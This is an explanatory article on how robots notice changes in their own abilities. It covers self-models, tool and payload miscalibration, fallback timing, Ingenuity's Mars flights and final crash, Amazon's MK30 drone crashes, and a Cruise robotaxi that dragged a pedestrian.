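# How robots notice that their own abilities have changed: cases, self-monitoring methods and safe fallback

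## What a robot's self-model is and why it goes out of date

To choose actions well, a robot's software needs to predict what each command will do, such as how far the arm will swing, how much the gripper can lift or how long the legs will take to stop. These predictions fit one machine in one condition, and a robot's condition changes all the time as it picks things up, swaps tools, heats up, wears out or walks onto wet floors. Often the only sign of a change is a motion that differs slightly from the prediction.

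### Effective capability

A robot's effective capability is what it can actually do now, with its present body, tool, load and surroundings. The figures on a data sheet describe a new machine under the manufacturer's test conditions. An engineer cannot rate the body alone and add the other factors later. For example, an arm that lifts 10 kg close to its wrist may not hold 10 kg at the end of a long tool, and a leg with healthy motors cannot push off properly on ice. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "body" to mean the actuators, the controller and any load together, because those three jointly turn a command into motion. That definition covers most of what matters for an arm on a bench, but it leaves out air and ground, which determined what happened to Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, as much as its rotors did.

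In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) list actuator wear, loose joints, sensor drift, a new payload and a replaced hand as changes that give the software no explicit signal. They also point out that the measurements that would reveal a change come from the same body that is changing. For example, if a joint's angle sensor slips by five degrees, the arm reaches the wrong place while its own readings show no error.

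### Three forms of self-model

A self-model is anything a robot uses to predict what its own commands will do, whether it is written out or learned. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) reserves "self-modeling" for robots that build and maintain a representation of their own dynamics, and contrasts it with control adaptation, in which the robot finds a policy that works without first modelling its own configuration. The broader definition includes robots whose designers never set out to give them a self-model.

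The most explicit form is a set of equations with measured parameters. For an arm, the standard equation gives the torque $\tau$ that the joints need at joint angles $\theta$:

$$\tau = M(\theta)\ddot{\theta} + C(\theta,\dot{\theta})\dot{\theta} + g(\theta) + f(\dot{\theta})$$

The equation's terms cover the arm's inertia, the forces that arise when several joints turn at once, gravity, and friction. Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, fitted 39 parameters of this equation for a cheap seven-joint arm by driving it through prescribed motions and recording the motor currents. When they repeated one trajectory 26 days later, the resulting model's error on fresh motions differed by only 1.25%. So the equation can stay accurate for about a month if nothing happens to the arm. But the team writes that a payload, a different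 mounting orientation or a replaced actuator would "invalidate the model rather than degrade it". They also expect friction and motor response to drift with temperature over a long session.

A self-model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be badly wrong about a motion the test barely covered. In the same study, some of the rejected candidates differed from the accepted model by only 2.3 to 6.6% in predicted torque for random accelerations, even in their worst poses. Along one particular direction of motion in those poses, their predictions were wrong by 244 to 637%, with the sign reversed.

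Fixed limits are a cruder form of self-model. An engineer sets a maximum load, a maximum speed or a curve, and the robot works within it. TM Robot's *DECAY CHART OF END-OF-ARM PAYLOAD VS. CENTER OF GRAVITY DISTANCE* is a typical example. It shows how the permitted load depends on the distance between the load's centre of gravity and the mounting flange, and the maker warns that exceeding the torque limits may shorten the robot's life or damage it. Such a curve amounts to a prediction that the arm can handle any load below it, but the prediction holds only if the actual load matches the one someone checked against the chart.

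The last form of self-model is implicit in a learned policy, a trained network that turns sensor readings into commands. Its training data came from robots in a particular condition. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands, usually for a short sequence of movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the type to RT-2, whose makers took a network already trained on web images and text and trained it further on robot data. Researchers test many VLAs on *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks on which the best policies now succeed almost every time.

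Engineers often deploy such a network as a frozen policy, meaning that its weights stay the same while conditions change around it. It has no editable entry for "payload". Every demonstration it learned from rests on the assumption that a command to move 2 cm produces 2 cm of motion, and a camera image does not reveal when that assumption fails. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a mug, which can look the same full or empty. They also report results from RoboTwin-Phys, a benchmark that varies physical conditions together with table geometry and camera position. The success rate of one well-known VLA, π0.5, fell from 76.8% to 31.6% on this benchmark, while changes to appearance and layout alone lowered success by at most 6 points. Because the benchmark changes several things at once, the whole drop cannot be attributed to hidden physics, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much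 of it can.

### A tool change, worked through

Suppose an arm carries a 2 kg gripper whose centre of mass is 0.1 m from the wrist joint. When the arm holds the gripper out horizontally, gravity exerts a torque of about 2 N m on the wrist (mass × gravitational acceleration × distance, or 2 × 9.81 × 0.1). A technician then replaces the gripper with a longer tool that also weighs 2 kg but has its centre of mass 0.4 m from the joint. The torque in the same position is now about 7.8 N m, but nobody has updated the robot's settings, so they still describe the gripper.

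The weight is the same as before, so a check that only weighs the tool would find nothing wrong. Almost everything else is off:

- **Holding still.** The controller supplies 2 N m against gravity and falls about 5.9 N m short. The tool droops until position feedback makes up the difference.
- **Starting and stopping.** Resistance to turning grows with the square of the distance. If we treat each tool as a point mass, the new one is sixteen times harder to swing, so the wrist tends to lag, overshoot and take longer to stop.
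- **Clearance.** Software that still plans around the gripper's fingertips can drive the longer tool into a table it should have cleared.
- **Feeling contact.** Some controllers infer a touch from torque that the model cannot explain, and Oaki and colleagues describe an observer of this kind. Here the unexplained 5.9 N m is what a person would cause by pressing on the middle of the tool with about 15 N. The arm may stop for a push that never happened. If an engineer has loosened the threshold to get rid of such stops, it may carry on through a real one.

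Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* warns that wrong payload or centre of gravity settings can lead to incorrect movements, then to protective stops, damage to the robot and unsafe operation. The correct settings can change even when the tool stays the same. In the company's example, a 0.8 kg gripper picks up a 1.35 kg workpiece, which moves the combined centre of gravity from 52 mm to 132 mm from the flange. The mass increases to 2.7 times its original value, but the torque about the flange increases nearly sevenfold. Universal Robots' *CODE 162* lists wrongly entered mass or centre of gravity as the probable cause of the stop.

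Small errors in a self-model matter much less. In *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025), researchers mounted a 0.73 kg hand on an arm that can carry 10 kg. Their model's average error in predicted torque was 7.15% without the hand's details and 6.16% with them, a difference that would affect few tasks. Every self-model is wrong to some degree, so it makes sense to call one miscalibrated only when its predictions about the robot's abilities or state are wrong in a way that affects decisions.

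A robot can observe its command-response mismatch, the difference between the motion it commanded and the motion that followed. Measuring this mismatch requires no camera or human label, which makes it attractive as evidence. But the mismatch alone may not identify the cause, because a drooping wrist fits a long tool, a heavy tool or a weak motor equally well. It also appears only after the robot has moved. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* that a policy working from its first camera image commits to its first chunk of movements with no information about any such change in its tool or motors.

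### The argument for speed

One reason for fast self-monitoring is that a robot's abilities change during operation as well as between jobs. For example, when a gripper closes on a workpiece, the load changes in the middle of a program, without a maintenance check.

The second premise is that the robot keeps acting on its old self-model until something interrupts it. This is true by definition of a frozen policy. It is also true of a conventional controller that relies on a payload figure someone entered earlier by hand.

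Third, some physical outcomes cannot be undone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists unsafe contact, equipment damage and physical harm, some of it irreversible, among the results of errors in robot software. This is easy to miss in simulation, where a scene can be reset. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored a saved state and ran the scene again to test whether a failing robot could still have recovered. A stripped gear or a crushed finger cannot be restored this way, and a high score on a simulated benchmark is little evidence of how often a robot would have caused either.

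From these premises it follows that the robot must finish its whole response before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The fallback is the simpler behaviour a robot switches to when it can no longer rely on its normal one. The right-hand side is the time budget, counted from the moment of the change. The third term on the left is easy to forget, but a switch that begins in safe conditions can still finish outside them. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a mathematical treatment of robots near the limits of their performance, therefore requires the monitor to forecast the robot's state at the end of the switch.

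In an invented but plausible example, a tool moves at 1 m/s towards a fixture 0.3 m away. Detection takes 0.1 s and the decision 0.05 s, so the tool travels 0.15 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 0.1 m, and the tool stops with 5 cm to spare. If a longer tool halves the deceleration the wrist can manage, braking takes 0.2 m and the tool hits the fixture, even though the alarm was just as quick. The change that made the alarm necessary also made the fallback slower, and a robot that plans its braking with the old self-model will not allow for that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says more generally that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to move and the assumptions behind the fallback.

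The argument is sound within its premises, but it requires only that the robot doubt its old model and get to safety in time. The robot doesn't have to learn its new abilities within the budget. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system that separates these steps in roughly this way. It can suspend part of the body model during a task when evidence contradicts that part, but it activates a replacement only after validation. The argument also loses its force where the third premise fails. If the worst outcome is that a box of cream cheese lands short of its basket, the robot can take its time.

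Reacting too quickly can also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues object to adaptation methods that keep adjusting when nothing has changed, because this makes a healthy robot perform worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say that a false alarm can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

### Three rival answers

A robot may not need to notice changes in its abilities if engineers leave fixed margins wide enough to cover any likely change. For high-torque screwdriving, Universal Robots recommends keeping the tool mounting light and its centre of gravity well away from the edge of the permitted curve. Margins require no detection time, raise no false alarms and are easy for an inspector to check. The light hand on the UR10 is evidence in their favour. However, they limit the robot's strength and speed all the time to guard against rare problems. They also protect only against changes in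 the quantities somebody thought to limit, so a generous weight margin would not have helped with the long tool.

A second answer is to train the policy in advance on different masses, frictions and delays until it works across all of them. This also needs no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues describe PolySim, a method that trained a humanoid controller in several simulators at once; the controller then ran on a real Unitree G1 robot without further training. However, the training covers only the range of conditions somebody chose. A policy with no information about its current load also cannot identify which of the training conditions it is in, and later tests on an arm with an unseen load exposed this weakness.

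The third answer is to stop and wait for a person. Universal Robots insists on a version of this, cautioning that anyone who resets a warning without fixing its cause risks damaging the robot and injuring people. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, this is probably the best policy available, since a technician can find a wrong tool setting faster and more reliably than most algorithms. But something must still detect the fault, and a technician must be available, which rules the policy out on Mars. The robot must also be able to stop safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone.

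### Three separate questions

A robot that monitors itself may need to determine whether something has changed, what it can still do, and what it should do now. Treating these as a single skill causes much confusion in this field. With the long tool, an unexplained torque of 5.9 N m at the wrist shows that something has changed. An estimate of the new load and its distance shows what the robot can still do and allows the controller to work out a safe speed. The robot could then slow down, set the tool on the bench or call the technician.

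Detecting a change, identifying its cause, estimating the new ability and choosing a response are separate problems. An arm can reliably detect a mismatch without identifying whether the cause is a tool or a failing motor. It can stop correctly without diagnosing the fault. It can also estimate its new strength to within a few percent and still choose a bad action. Nguyen and colleagues find a similar gap between research traditions: training on varied conditions and adjusting online both help a robot cope with change, but neither specifies when adaptation should begin, so a separate monitor has to trigger it.

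The third question also depends on what the robot can reach. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug when its planned motion becomes unsafe. Setting the mug down is a sensible fallback only if the robot can get to a suitable surface. Afterwards, the robot still has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable, and work out what remains of the task, before it proposes another movement.

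## Ingenuity on Mars: thinner air, then sand without features

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that NASA's Perseverance rover carried to Jezero Crater on Mars in 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built it, planned up to five test flights in 30 days. It made 72 in almost three years, so for most of that time it flew in conditions its designers had not prepared it for. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) notes that signals take at least five minutes to arrive, so nobody could steer the helicopter from Earth. The team sent a flight plan, and the helicopter flew it alone and sent back data afterwards.

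During 2021, the Martian air thinned with the season, reducing the thrust Ingenuity's rotors could produce. The team adapted over several weeks, using a forecast and a cautious test. Two years later, the helicopter reached sand so smooth that its camera could not measure how fast it was moving, and about twelve seconds without a speed measurement ended the mission.

### Thinner air

JPL had prepared Ingenuity for air densities between 0.0145 and 0.0185 kg/m³, or 1.2 to 1.5% of the density at sea level on Earth, because it expected to finish within a few months of landing. In September 2021 the chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explained in NASA's *Flying on Mars Is Getting Harder and Harder* that the afternoon density might soon fall to 0.012 kg/m³. At 0.0145 the rotors could produce at least 30% more thrust than the helicopter needed to hover, and it used this margin to take off, climb, manoeuvre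 and follow uneven ground. At 0.012 the margin could shrink to 8%, which is close to stall, the point at which a steeper blade angle adds drag but no more lift.

A simplified calculation reproduces the 8%. The most thrust a rotor can give before it stalls is roughly proportional to the air density $\rho$ and to the square of the rotor speed $\Omega$. Starting from the known 30% margin at 0.0145 kg/m³ and the usual 2,537 revolutions per minute (rpm), the ratio of maximum thrust to weight is

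$$\frac{T_{\max}}{W} \approx 1.30 \times \frac{\rho}{0.0145} \times \left(\frac{\Omega}{2537}\right)^2$$

With $\rho$ = 0.012 and the rotor speed unchanged, the formula gives 1.30 × 0.83 = 1.08, which is the 8% margin. Raising the speed to 2,700 rpm multiplies this by 1.13, to about 1.22. At 2,800 rpm it would be 1.31, slightly more than the helicopter started with. The formula leaves out motor power and the behaviour of blades near the speed of sound, so it shows only what a faster rotor could gain if nothing else went wrong.

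Spinning the rotors at 2,800 rpm carried two risks. Sound travels about a quarter more slowly on Mars than on Earth, so with some wind and forward motion, the blade tips could meet the air at nearly 0.8 of the speed of sound. Drag rises steeply somewhere above that. JPL expected Ingenuity's blades to stay below the speed where this happens but had never confirmed it in a test. The new rotor speed might also match a resonance, a frequency at which the structure shakes strongly, and the shaking could break hardware or spoil the sensor readings that keep the helicopter level.

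The team therefore tested the rotors on the ground first. On 15 September Ingenuity spun them up to 2,800 rpm, held that speed briefly and stopped. NASA's *2,800 RPM Spin a Success, but Flight 14 Delayed to Post Conjunction* reports that the data showed no resonances. The next step was a short hop at 2,700 rpm, deliberately slower than the speed just tested.

The helicopter cancelled that hop itself. Before every flight, its software moved the six small motors that set the angle of the rotor blades through a sequence of positions and checked that each motor reached them. This is active probing, which means making small test movements to measure one's own response. On 18 September, two of the motors oscillated by about one degree around their commanded positions. The software called off the flight but could not identify the cause. The engineers suspected wear in the gearboxes, or an unusual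 load left by the position in which the rotor had stopped after the fast spin. Two repeat tests went normally but did not settle the cause. Mars then passed behind the Sun, and the team stopped sending commands until mid-October.

Ingenuity finally made Flight 14 on 24 October. According to NASA's *Flight 14 Successful*, the helicopter flew for 23 seconds, rose 5 m and moved 2 m sideways to avoid a sand ripple. Science News' *Ingenuity is still flying on Mars* reported that the density of the Martian air had fallen as forecast, from about 1.5% of Earth's to about 1%.

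Nearly six weeks passed between the ground spin and the hop. The delay was acceptable because the density changed over months and waiting did not harm a parked helicopter. Weather could change the density faster. A dust storm in January 2022 lowered it by about 7%, which in the calculation above would have reduced an 8% margin to almost zero. At 2,700 rpm, a margin of about 13% would have remained, but the team still kept the helicopter on the ground for about a month.

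### Measuring speed by watching the ground

The sand removed the information the helicopter used to work out its own motion, but it left the rotors as strong as before.

NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains how Ingenuity tracked its motion. An inertial measurement unit measured the helicopter's acceleration and rotation. Software added up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. The control system used the results to adjust the rotors 500 times a second.

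Small errors also add up. If the software is wrong by a constant one degree about which way is down, part of the rotors' thrust pushes the helicopter sideways without the software accounting for it. In Martian gravity, 3.7 m/s², the error in sideways velocity grows by about 0.065 m/s every second. It would exceed the landing gear's design limit for sideways speed, about 0.5 m/s, in less than eight seconds. A real tilt error would not stay constant, but the example shows why the helicopter could not rely on its inertial sensors alone for long.

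A downward-looking camera supplied the corrections. It took 30 pictures a second, and for each one the software went through the same steps:

1. Read the timestamp to establish when the camera took the picture.
2. Predict where features from earlier pictures, such as rocks or the edges of ripples, should now appear.
3. Find where they actually appear.
4. Use the difference to correct the estimates of position, velocity and tilt.

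A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merged these corrections with the inertial data and laser altimeter readings. JPL designed the navigation method for flat, pebbly ground, and on smooth sand the third step may find too few features to correct anything.

### Flight 6: a false estimate that did no harm

On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the camera system lost one picture after 54 seconds, and every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software then kept correcting its estimates for errors that did not exist.

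NASA's account does not include the size of the timing error. If it was one picture interval, a thirtieth of a second, the ground would have appeared about 13 cm out of place at the planned speed of 4 m/s. In a perfectly steady hover, the same fault would cause no apparent displacement. The apparent displacement therefore depended on the helicopter's motion, and each correction for it changed the motion again. The helicopter began to rock back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees, with spikes in power consumption.

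It flew like this for well over a minute and landed within about 5 m of its target. NASA credits two design decisions. The control system had a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate large errors, including timing errors. The software also stopped using camera images in the last part of every descent, to keep the estimates smooth. Once it did so on Flight 6, the rocking stopped and the helicopter touched down at its normal speed.

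This is good evidence that design margin can be an alternative to reassessment. Nothing on board diagnosed the fault or estimated what the helicopter could still do. Engineers worked that out later from recorded data. Some luck was also involved, since JPL had chosen to have the helicopter ignore its camera when near the ground for a different reason.

### Warnings over sand

The team knew early on that Ingenuity was flying over terrain its navigation system was not designed for. Before Flight 9, in July 2021, engineers simulated the route, planned for the helicopter to slow down where it dipped into a crater, adjusted the navigation software and marked out a landing area with a radius of 50 m, according to NASA. The flight succeeded, and the helicopter landed 47 m from the centre, 3 m inside the edge of the area.

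A more specific warning followed that December. *Flight 19*, an update by Cacan, one of the helicopter's pilots, reported that the software had raised warnings during the Flight 18 landing because it had too few features to track. The team had picked the site for its lack of rocks, which made landing safe but navigation hard. Before the next take-off, the team changed the fault-protection settings because the same warning might have brought the helicopter down mid-climb. That was a reasonable response to a false alarm, but the episode also shows that the software could detect a shortage of features two years before the crash, and that its automatic response was already awkward.

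That response was a routine called LAND-NOW, which abandoned the flight plan and landed the helicopter where it was. On Flight 53, in July 2023, the camera images went out of sync with the inertial data in a way the team had not seen in 52 flights or in years of ground tests. LAND-NOW brought the helicopter down safely. Travis Brown, the chief engineer, argues in NASA's *The Long Wait* that landing quickly is the right response to nearly every fault, because a helicopter is so unstable and leaves so little time to react.

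A software update in October 2022 let the helicopter shift its landing point away from dangerous-looking ground, including during the emergency landings it used as a fallback. A month before Flight 53, engineers found that the diversion and emergency landing functions could interact in a potentially fatal way, so they blocked diversions during emergencies.

By December 2023 Ingenuity was among steep sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) calls the terrain below the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand the helicopter had ever flown over. At a briefing in December 2024, Brown said that navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70 but was still within past experience, SpaceNews reported. On Flight 71, on 6 January 2024, navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times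 the sideways speed JPL had designed it for, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It had no apparent damage.

### Flight 72

Twelve days later, the team flew it on a short vertical hop to check its systems and find out where it was. JPL and AeroVironment, which had helped build the helicopter, afterwards prepared a detailed assessment for publication as a NASA technical report. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) announced the main findings before the report was published.

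| Time after take-off | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 s | Climb to 12 m, hover, photographs | Flight data |
| 19 s | Descent begins | Flight data |
| About 20 s | Too few surface features to track | Flight data |
| 20 to 32 s | Velocity estimate goes wrong, sideways speed builds up | Inference |
| By 32 s | Helicopter on the surface, communication lost | Flight data |
| Touchdown | Fast sideways contact with a sloping ripple | Inference from later photographs |
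| Just afterwards | Body pitches and rolls, blades snap | Photographs of the damage; inferred sequence |

The most important step in the explanation, that missing features led to the sideways speed, is thus an inference, although a well-supported one. Photographs show that the helicopter bounced and threw sand away from its landing gear, much as it had on Flight 71. JPL's announcement gives no figure for the speed.

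Soon after the flight, project officials thought the rotors had struck the ground, but Grip later told CBS News (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*) that no blade had touched it. JPL now considers it most likely that the helicopter came down moving sideways on what was probably the steepest slope of any of its flights, and that its body rotated abruptly until it sat flush with the surface. The rotor was stiff and spinning fast, so the blades had to turn with it almost instantly, which bent them beyond their limits. All four snapped about a third of the way in from the tip. The unbalanced rotor then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the surge in power demand cut the radio link.

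The matching breaks support this account because they suggest that all four blades met similar loads, and a structural analysis found a weak point where they broke. The timing is less certain. Grip said at the briefing that fatigue, or hidden damage from Flight 71, could have made the blades fail just before landing instead of just after. If so, the helicopter was already less capable before take-off, and the team had wrongly assumed that a landing with no visible damage had done none.

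### Would wider margins have been enough?

Ingenuity's record is strong evidence for wide design margins, which protected it more than any self-monitoring method could have. JPL intended the helicopter to make five flights. It survived a corrupted navigation system on its sixth, and on its seventy-first it withstood a landing at five times the sideways speed it was designed for. Because energy grows with the square of speed, that landing involved 25 times the sideways energy its designers had allowed for.

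With the one-degree tilt error described earlier, Ingenuity would reach a sideways speed limit of 0.5 m/s in less than eight seconds and a limit of 2.5 m/s in almost 39 seconds, three times as long as the final descent. A wider margin delays the harm but does not speed up detection or fallback. This works well against an error that stays within bounds, as the timestamp fault did, but an error that grows for as long as information is missing will eventually exceed any fixed margin.

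The margin also depended on the slope and the condition of the blades. The helicopter could apparently survive less sideways speed on a steeper slope, or with blades weakened by the earlier landing, than on Flight 71's patch of sand, so the team could learn little about one surface from a test on the other.

On an aircraft, widening one margin can narrow another. An 8% thrust margin on a 1.8 kg helicopter amounts to 144 g of spare lift. The extra weight of legs and blades strong enough for a fast sideways landing on a slope would have had to stay within that 144 g, or the team would have had to give up flying in the thin summer air. Wide margins were therefore not enough here, although margins kept the helicopter flying long enough to reach the sand.

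### What twelve seconds allowed

Even if the software had marked its velocity estimate as unreliable at 20 seconds, LAND-NOW would have achieved nothing, because the helicopter was already landing.

Ingenuity could have ignored the camera and relied on its inertial sensors, as it did in the last moments of Flight 6. It had just been hovering, so it probably started with a good estimate of its speed. To keep its horizontal speed below 0.5 m/s for twelve seconds, it would have needed an average tilt error of less than about 0.6 degrees, which is a tight limit. It may have done something like this anyway, because a filter that receives no usable features continues on inertial data alone. But if the filter accepted a few false matches, ignoring the camera at once would have helped. JPL's announcement does not distinguish between these possibilities.

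Climbing back to 12 m looks more promising. The camera had apparently found enough features to track there a moment earlier, and the battery probably had energy left, since previous flights had lasted up to 170 seconds. A few seconds of hovering might have restored the estimate and allowed a second attempt. If the camera had still found too few features, the helicopter would have kept drifting and then landed at a higher speed.

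*Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) tested this kind of retry with a drone. A safety filter sent the drone back to a hover when its landing speed seemed likely to exceed a limit of 0.5 m/s. The camera-based estimate of vertical speed ran about half a second late, so eight of ten interventions were unnecessary, though each delayed the landing by only a few seconds. All 51 trials reached the deck, and 49 met the speed limit. In one of the two that missed it, the velocity estimate had failed and read zero all the way down, which would not trigger the filter. The paper leaves for future work a filter that accounts for the age and validity of its speed estimate.

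Ingenuity had at least part of that missing check, since its software could report that it had too few features. But it had no good way to respond to that report, because its only fallback was to land, and landing required an accurate velocity estimate.

Engineers are now working on the tracking. The investigation recommended navigation that can cope with terrain that has few visual features. A NASA caption carried by Cosmos Observatory describes test flights of new software over sand dunes in Death Valley and the Mojave Desert. NASA (2026) plans to fly three more Mars helicopters under the name SkyFall.

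Ingenuity's best opportunity probably came in the twelve days before take-off. The team had a precedent for the hop. After the emergency landing on Flight 53, a short vertical flight had established the helicopter's position, and normal flights had resumed. But a timing fault unrelated to the terrain had caused that landing. After Flight 71 the helicopter was still among the ripples that had disrupted its navigation. In 2021 the team had tested the dangerous part, the higher rotor speed, with the helicopter on the ground. They could test navigation over sand only by flying, and the flight had to end with a landing on the same sand.

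## Two delivery drones and a robotaxi that misjudged their own situation

Ingenuity's last flight went wrong when its software ran short of information about its own motion. A robot can also have plenty of information and still reach a definite but false result. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell in Oregon because their software had determined that they were already on the ground. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her still underneath. Engineers had intended both responses to improve safety. A drone should stop its propellers once it has landed, and a car should get out of traffic after a minor collision.

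### Landed at 66 metres

The MK30 is a delivery drone that takes off and lands vertically on six propellers and flies on wings in between. It weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) without a package, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software on two MK30s at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its pad to land, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). It cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

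The drones measured their altitude with lidar, which times a pulse of light on its way to the ground and back. From 66 m, the round trip takes about 0.44 microseconds, but a raindrop one metre below the sensor reflects light back in under 7 nanoseconds, which can make the ground look closer. Software normally has to reject such faint early echoes. Bloomberg reviewed documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, and reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) describes the change as an increase in the lidar's sensitivity. The lidar then gave a false altitude, which the software treated as confirmation of touchdown, and the landing routine shut down the motors.

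Rain's role is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause for one of the drones, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which does not mention weather. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The bad altitude reading and the false landing are therefore well established, but the trigger is not. Rain is at least plausible, because Amazon later found that dust could occasionally interfere with an altitude sensor on the same model. Amazon says this never caused a safety event in service.

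Other readings could have contradicted the lidar. The drone had been 66 m up a moment earlier, too recently to have reached the ground, and its motors were still producing enough thrust to hold up 35 kg. An accelerometer would have been less useful, since it gives the same reading in a steady hover as at rest on a pad. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna declined to describe how the altitude system works, so it is unclear which of these checks the software could have made.

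The drones had no urgent reason to shut down. Leaving the propellers on for a few more seconds after a real landing wastes some battery, and it endangers people only if they are close by. After the shutdown there was very little time. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds, and some of that height has to be left for braking. If the drone falls for a time $t$ and the restarted motors can then slow it at a rate $a$, the height it uses is

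$$h = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2 \left(1 + \frac{g}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the propellers can produce 1.5 times the drone's weight in thrust, so $a$ is half of $g$. Both drones would then have needed full thrust again within about two seconds. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the drone stays upright and the propellers regain their speed instantly.

Leaving the motors on would clearly have been safer, but a drone that cannot rely on its altimeter still has to land. One way is to descend slowly until a contact sensor detects the ground.

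### The missing switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two such sensors, metal prongs that stuck out of its underside until the ground pushed them in on landing. Squat switches like these are common on aircraft landing gear. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) indicated one.

The squat switches were valuable because they detected contact with the ground, whereas a lidar measures how long light takes to return. Rain, dust or a badly chosen lidar setting cannot push in the switch's metal prong. A second lidar of the same kind would have been a much weaker check, because lidars on two separate drones, in the same air and with the same software, led to the same error within four minutes.

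The MK27's arrangement also had a weakness, because the two switches could outvote the lidar and could fail together. If a hard landing jammed both prongs in the pressed position, the drone might register a landing during its next flight, regardless of the lidar reading.

Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon removed the switches. Engineers often drop parts that seem redundant to save cost and weight. The FAA's figures for the empty drone and its 5-pound payload add up to the maximum take-off weight of 83 pounds, so any added sensor weight would mean a lighter package. Amazon's plans for landing had also changed. It had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, but the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet and lands only at the end of the trip.

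Amazon rejects the suggestion that removing the switches led to the crashes. Kudrna called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The objection has some force, because an MK30 with squat switches would have run different landing software, and an update that mishandled one altitude reading could also have mishandled the switches' vote. Nobody has flown that drone in those conditions. But it is hard to dispute that working switches would have been unpressed at 66 m, and that a landing rule requiring at least one pressed switch would have kept the motors running.

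Kudrna told Bloomberg that Amazon now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes in March 2025. Amazon says its safety work includes looking for single points of failure, such as a component and its backup that share a power supply. A landing decision that depends on one altitude reading is the same kind of weakness, but it is harder to find by disabling parts. Amazon's engineers deliberately stop a motor in flight, or disable the main flight computer, and check that the drone gets home, but on 16 December the motors and computers were apparently working.

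An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the company expects such incidents at a closed site where it pushes aircraft past their limits. A test range is the right place to discover a fault like this, but every delivery includes a return to the pad.

### A car that pulled over

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It had nobody on board, and staff in Arizona gave remote help only when the car sent a request. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan in the lane next to the robotaxi hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

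The most detailed evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical analysis. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The times below are from this timeline and count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

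| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; the car is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The car sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
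| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The car enters a degraded mode and gradually slows |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, cautioned that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The unfavourable details in the reports are therefore more credible, and they make up most of the case against the pullover.

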